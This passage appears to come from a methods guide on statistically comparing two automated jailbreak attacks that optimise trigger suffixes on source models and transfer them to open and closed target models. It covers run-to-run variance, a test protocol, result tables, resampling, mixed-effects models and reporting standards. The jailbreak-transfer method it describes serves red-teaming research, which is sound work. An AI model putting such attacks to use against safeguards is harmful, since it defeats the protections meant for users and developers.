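The team starts with a pilot on 100 validation prompts, using one trigger from each attack. A's trigger succeeds on 40 prompts and B's on 30. If the two sets of results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

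√(0.4 × 0.6 / 100 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 100) = 0.067, or 6.7 points.

The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or 13 points, so the 10-point lead could easily be chance.

But both triggers ran on the same prompts, and some prompts are easier than others. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the difference on each prompt, which removes the variation that both sides share. Suppose both triggers worked on 26 prompts, only A's on 14, only B's on 4, and neither on 56. The paired standard error is

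√[(0.14 + 0.04 − 0.10²) / 100] = 0.041, or 4.1 points.

The margin falls to 8 points, and the interval runs from 2 to 18. McNemar's test, which uses only the 18 prompts on which the triggers disagreed, gives a similar result. If the triggers were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would happen about 3% of the time.

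The team now has decent evidence that this trigger from attack A beats this trigger from attack B, but very little evidence about which attack is better, because another run of either would give a different trigger.

Assume that the success rates of triggers from the same attack vary between runs with a standard deviation of 15 points. (In Meade and colleagues' replication on Llama2-7B-Chat it was 20.) With three runs per attack, this variation alone gives the difference a standard error of

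√(15² / 3 + 15² / 3) = 12.2 points.

Adding prompts doesn't help, because it only measures the same six triggers more precisely. If A's triggers scored 25%, 40% and 55%, and B's scored 15%, 30% and 45%, A's average would be 10 points higher, with a margin of error of 34 points. That margin comes from a t-test, which allows for how imprecisely three runs per method estimate the spread.

Three runs per method are also too few for a permutation test, which measures how often randomly relabelling the triggers would produce a gap this large. There are only 20 ways to divide six triggers into two groups of three. Even if every trigger from A beat every trigger from B, two of the 20 divisions would be that extreme, so the p-value can't go below 10%. With four runs per method, it can go as low as 3%.

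For R runs per attack and n prompts, the standard error is roughly

SE = √(2 × σ_run² / R + σ_prompt² / n).

Here σ_run is the spread between runs, and σ_prompt is how much A's lead over B varies from prompt to prompt. With σ_run at 15 points and σ_prompt at 30, the standard errors in points are:

| Runs per attack | 100 prompts | 200 prompts | 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.6 | 12.4 | 12.3 |
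| 10 | 7.3 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| 50 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 3.1 |

Going from 3 to 10 runs reduces the standard error far more than going from 100 to 1,000 prompts. To detect a true 10-point difference four times out of five, the team needs the standard error of the difference to be about 10 / 2.8 = 3.6 points, so it plans 50 runs per attack and 200 test prompts.

That takes a lot of compute but is possible. Mazeika and colleagues needed 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre chip, for one single-prompt GCG search on a 7-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a search with 25 training prompts takes up to 8.3 hours, and 100 such searches take up to about five weeks on one chip.

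Near-duplicate prompts reduce the effective size of the test set. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the usual correction:

effective number of prompts = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ],

where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. If the 200 prompts came in families of ten with a correlation of 0.1, they would be worth about 105 independent ones.

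Sampling several replies per prompt also reduces the variance of a model's score, but only to a limit. In one of Miller's examples, the prompts' success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Averaging four replies per prompt halves the variance of a single model's score, and no number of replies can cut it by more than two thirds. Greedy decoding removes the randomness from replies, but it turns a prompt with a 60% success rate into a certain success and one with a 40% rate into a certain failure. In a similar example of Miller's, this triples the variance between prompts.

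### The protocol

1. The team picks models from separate families: two open source models, one open validation model, two open targets and one closed target. It divides the requests into training, validation and test sets.
2. It runs both attacks with the same templates, system prompts, precision, token filter and limit on trigger length. The choice among reasonable configurations moved GCG's success rate by 14 points, which is more than the difference the team hopes to detect. For B it uses the original code, or checks that its own version reproduces the published result.
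3. It tries 20 random settings for each attack, with the same compute per run, and scores the triggers on the validation prompts and model. One run can easily be 15 points off, so it repeats the five best settings with four new seeds each before choosing. It also plots the expected best score against the number of trials.
4. It writes the chosen settings, the judges, the success criterion and the main analysis into a dated public file. Nobody opens the test set before then.
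5. It runs each attack 50 times with new seeds, 25 times on each source model, and keeps every result, including failed searches. A run covers everything the attack involves. If A consists of 50 searches followed by a choice of the best trigger, all 50 count as one run.
6. It sends the finished triggers to the targets as text. Random strings and unmodified requests get the same number of replies per prompt as the triggers.
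7. It shuffles all the replies and removes anything that shows which attack produced them. Two automatic judges score every reply, and people label a sample from each attack and target, also without knowing the source. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 replies for any new method.

On the closed target, the team alternates between A, B and the controls over a few days and records the dates. Chao and colleagues reported that GCG triggers made on Vicuna succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), GCG's success rate on GPT models fell to about 5% after the triggers became public, probably because OpenAI had patched the models. If the team had tested B before such a patch and A after it, B would have looked much better just because it was tested first.

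Tuning takes 40 searches per attack and the main experiment takes 50, so the study needs 180 searches for the two attacks. That is about 1,500 hours on one chip, or about eight days on eight chips.

### The result

Each cell gives the average success rate, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets. The closed target received only five randomly drawn triggers per row, each on 50 requests.

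| Source | Attack | On the source itself | Target 1 | Target 2 | Closed target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | A | 71% (14) | 48% (19) | 34% (16) | 0 of 250 |
| Model 1 | B | 78% (11) | 34% (17) | 25% (14) | 0 of 250 |
| Model 2 | A | 62% (20) | 38% (18) | 40% (17) | 0 of 250 |
| Model 2 | B | 66% (18) | 29% (16) | 32% (16) | 0 of 250 |
| None | Random text | – | 5% | 3% | 0 of 250 |
| None | No added text | – | 4% | 2% | 0 of 250 |

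Across the four pairs of open models, A averages 40% and B averages 30%. If the spread between runs is as large as the team assumed, the standard error of A's lead is 3.7 points and its 95% interval runs from about 3 to 17 points. The claim holds, although the true lead could be quite small.

B does better on the source models, so a comparison without separate targets would have reversed the ranking of the attacks. The first column also shows that the searches usually succeeded, so the lower rates on the targets are mostly due to weak transfer.

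A's lead is largest, at 14 points, for transfer from Model 1 to Target 1. The team shouldn't report that as its main result, because the largest of four noisy differences is probably an overestimate. The intervals for single pairs are also wider, since each is based on 25 runs per attack instead of 50.

To calculate the overall interval from the data, the team can resample by trigger and by prompt:

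1. Draw 25 of A's 25 triggers from each source model at random, allowing repeats, and do the same for B.
2. Draw 200 of the 200 prompts in the same way. Use the same draw for both attacks, so that the comparison stays paired.
3. Calculate A's lead from the results for those triggers and prompts.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the leads.

If the test set contains families of similar prompts, the second step must draw whole families. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this with paraphrases of the same question. It also cites a finding that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, calculates paired and clustered intervals for language-model tests.

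Resampling can't make up for too few runs. With three runs per attack, it would put the standard error from variation between runs at about 10 points, when the true figure is 12.2. The estimate is too low because three triggers drawn with replacement from the original three vary less than three new ones would.

A mixed-effects model uses all the individual replies at once:

log odds of success = b₀ + b₁ × (1 for A, 0 for B) + pair effect + run effect + prompt effect + prompt-by-attack effect

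The run effect allows some triggers to be stronger than others, the prompt effect allows some requests to be easier, and the last term allows A's lead to differ between prompts. The model treats all three as random draws and estimates how widely each varies, so the margin of error for b₁ accounts for this variation. Without the run effect, the model would treat 200 replies to one trigger as 200 independent tests of the attack.

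Ball and colleagues used such a model for their triggers. Similarity between prompts alone explained less than 5% of the variance in success, but the model explained 61% to 79% when it included the prompt and trigger effects. Success therefore depends heavily on which trigger and which prompt someone tests.

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows that Miller's paired and clustered tests are special cases of a mixed model, which also extends to more than two systems. The paper notes that the result depends on including the right random effects, and reports that its own first attempt got them wrong. NIST applied the method to 22 language models and found narrower intervals than simple averages gave, but the method requires more assumptions. If resampling and the mixed model give conflicting results for A and B, the team should find out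 why before publishing either.

The coefficient b₁ is also easy to misread because it describes the effect for a given prompt and run, which is usually larger than the effect on the average success rates. For example, average rates of 40% and 30% correspond to an odds ratio of 1.56, but the odds ratio calculated from b₁ would usually be larger. The team should convert b₁ back into success rates.

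### What a zero shows

Neither attack ever succeeded on the closed target. For A, that is 0 of 500 replies, and the tempting conclusion is that its success rate there is below 0.6%. The bound comes from asking which rate would produce 500 failures in a row 5% of the time:

1 − 0.05^(1/500) = 0.6%.

But this assumes 500 independent trials, and the replies came from only ten triggers. Kaur stresses that the unit of the trial has to match the claim. For a claim about runs of A, the team has ten trials, so the 95% upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 26%. Up to about a quarter of A's runs could produce a trigger that works on this model, and the team might still have seen none in ten runs.

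Kaur gives a real example of the same confusion. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports harmful replies on 4 of 328 prompts, but the testers sampled five replies to each prompt. Readers can't calculate the share of harmful replies, which is what users would experience, from the published numbers.

A zero is also weak evidence if the attack would probably have failed on a vulnerable model too. If q₁ is the chance that a run succeeds on a vulnerable model and q₀ the chance that it succeeds on a safe one, n failed runs multiply the odds that the model is vulnerable by

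[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]^n.

Suppose runs never succeed on a safe model. If half of them would succeed on a vulnerable one, ten failures cut the odds that the target is vulnerable by a factor of about 1,000. If only 5% would succeed, ten failures cut those odds by just 40%. To estimate q₁, Kaur recommends a positive control, which is a model the testers know to be vulnerable. The two open targets partly serve that purpose here, since A's triggers worked on them.

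A test that finds no harmful replies can be informative if it includes enough independent trials. If a model gave harmful replies to 1% of prompts, the chance of seeing none in 299 independent prompts would be less than 5%. For a rate of 0.1%, it takes about 3,000 prompts to bring the chance below 5%. The result applies only to the attack and the kind of prompt that the team tested.

The zeros don't show whether A or B is better either, because comparing two low rates takes far more data than bounding one. Kaur calculates that distinguishing 1% from 0.5% with 80% power takes about 3,700 prompts in each group, even before allowing for variation between triggers.

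### What to report

The right-hand column gives what a small laboratory loses if it leaves an item out.

| Item | What to report | If a small laboratory drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Success criterion, population, conditions, attempts allowed | Nobody can tell what the numbers measure |
| Set-up | Model versions, dates, templates, system prompts, precision, code | Others can't repeat the study, and dropping it saves almost nothing |
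| Data | Three-way split of prompts and models, handling of duplicates | The success rates may be too high because of selection |
| Tuning | Trials and compute for each attack, range of settings | The claim covers only the settings used |
| Runs | Number of runs, result of each, failed searches | With one run each, the claim covers two triggers and not two attacks |
| Budget | Search compute, target calls and tuning, each listed separately | No claim about efficiency |
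| Sources | Source-by-target table, with success on each source | With one source, the claim covers only triggers made on that model |
| Targets | At least two unrelated models | With one target, the claim covers only that model |
| Closed target | Test dates, order of testing, number of triggers | No claim about commercial models |
| Controls | No added text and random text, with equal attempts | Any added text might have had the same effect |
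| Judging | Two judges, blind human labels, error rates for each attack | The claim is about a judge's verdicts, not about harmful replies |
| Statistics | Paired difference, with an interval that covers runs and prompts | No claim about new runs or new prompts |

The closed target, the second source and the second open target are the easiest to drop, because the claim without them is narrower but still clear. Dropping tuning is riskier, because if the laboratory invented A, it has probably spent months adjusting A's settings, and running both attacks "at default settings" would hide that.

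A laboratory with one chip and a spare week could run each attack ten times on one source model and test the triggers on one target with 100 prompts. At the spread assumed here, the standard error would be about 7 points, so the laboratory could reliably detect only differences of around 20 points or more. If attack A led by 10 points, the laboratory would have to report that it couldn't tell the two attacks apart.
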